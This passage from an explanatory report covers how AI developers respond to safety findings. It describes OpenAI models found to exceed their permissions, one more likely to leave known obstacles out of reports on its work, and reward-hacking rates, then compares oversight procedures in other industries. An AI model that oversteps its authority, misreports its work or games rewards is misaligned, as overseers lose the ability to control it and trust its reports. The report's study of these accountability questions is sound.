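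The faults may have been partly a side effect of an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. An agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also exceed its permissions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

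OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI had seen it go out of bounds in simulations, but held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when OpenAI's own tests found that the model exceeded its authority. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trusts only its own results, because the evidence about GPT-6 Astra was mixed. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra had stayed in scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Internal testers have practical advantages. They can repeat a test as often as they like, read all the logs and take a bad result straight to the people who decide on the release. They don't have to negotiate for access or for permission to publish. Companies don't publish a list of internal findings, so it is unknown how often those findings change a decision. Casper and his co-authors counted only outside findings, 14% of which had a documented response, so their study has no comparable figure for internal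 ones.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, so the public couldn't have learned about it from a release-day system card. People learned of the decision not to release it from the Wall Street Journal, and the coverage didn't include the model's scores or the level it should have reached.

That makes it hard to judge the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have corrected most of the problem and accepted what was left, but readers can't tell without the scores for all three models.

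Outsiders have tested the new model, though mostly for other things. The pre-release evaluations that thezvi lists covered biology and computer hacking. In December, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in a comparison by the AI safety company Gray Swan, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. A model that avoids this could still exceed its authority or give a misleading account of its work.

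### How other industries make a finding count

The Belfer Center researchers compared the accountability of AI evaluators with that of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. In those industries, a finding starts a procedure that the company can't ignore. The US rules below differ in how much they require.

| Industry | Duty to reply or correct | Who checks the correction | Power to stop |
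|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | The plant must correct the fault | Government inspectors at the plant | Inspectors can withhold the mark that meat needs before it can be sold |
| Drugs | A warning letter usually asks for a written reply within 15 working days | The Food and Drug Administration, before it closes the case | The agency can ask a court to seize products or halt production |
| Nuclear power | A notice of violation can require a written reply, normally within 20 days unless it sets another deadline, with the date of full compliance | The nuclear regulator's inspectors | The regulator can suspend a licence |
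| Transport | The Secretary of Transportation must answer the accident investigation board's recommendations within 90 days | The board tracks the responses | The board has none, but the aviation regulator can ground aircraft |
| Banking | The bank must correct problems that examiners list, on an agreed timetable | Examiners, before they close the matter | Regulators can order a bank to stop unsafe practices |

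The US Secretary of Transportation may reject a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board but must give reasons. This rule would be the easiest to copy. A similar duty for AI developers would not require agreement on how safe a model must be. A company that thought a test was badly designed could say so, and other specialists could judge its explanation.

A developer can reply to an outside finding without fixing the problem, so it matters whether anyone checks the correction. The Food and Drug Administration closes a warning letter only after verifying that the company has made the corrections. Outside evaluators of AI would need further access after their first report to do the same.

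Even a procedure with all these parts can fail if officials are slow to use their powers. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had found many of the weaknesses, but the bank had not corrected them in time.

### Proposals for AI developers

The Belfer Center researchers want formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. They argue that these could make companies respond more consistently, but their study doesn't test whether any particular mechanism would.

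Charnock and colleagues want developers to follow their published responses to embedded assessments with periodic progress reports. Readers could then match each finding with a promise and later with a result, which would fill much of the gap in the public record. But the reports would be voluntary, so a company could stop publishing them if it stopped making progress.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for checking AI-assisted research inside a company. A conditional pass would come with a deadline and assign the problem to the responsible manager, while a remediation finding would assign it to an executive. The auditors would return to check the correction, and any restrictions they had imposed would stay until they had verified it. Delay would then hurt the company, which at present can often keep using or selling a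 model while it considers a finding.

The proposal leaves the details of the response to the company's own safety framework, so the company could set itself generous deadlines. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes an outside authority to designate and oversee the evaluators. The company would document its corrections and justify them to the evaluator and the authority, both of which would have the full findings. The evaluator would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix had not caused related faults elsewhere. Businesses that use the model would receive the findings relevant to them, without the developer's trade secrets.

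Retesting would have to continue with each new model, since a fault fixed in one version may return in another. Deadlines for developers' replies would also have to suit the pace of releases. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest Astra model for 75 days. With a 90-day deadline to answer AISI's report of 28 September, OpenAI could have replied more than a month after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

If a company doesn't act, the remaining step is to escalate to a board or a government, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. A board can respond quickly and see confidential evidence, but its members have to consider what a delay would cost the company. A government has less reason to protect the launch date, but it needs the power to intervene. The European Commission has that power under the AI Act, but AISI, which made the finding about GPT-6 Astra, does not.
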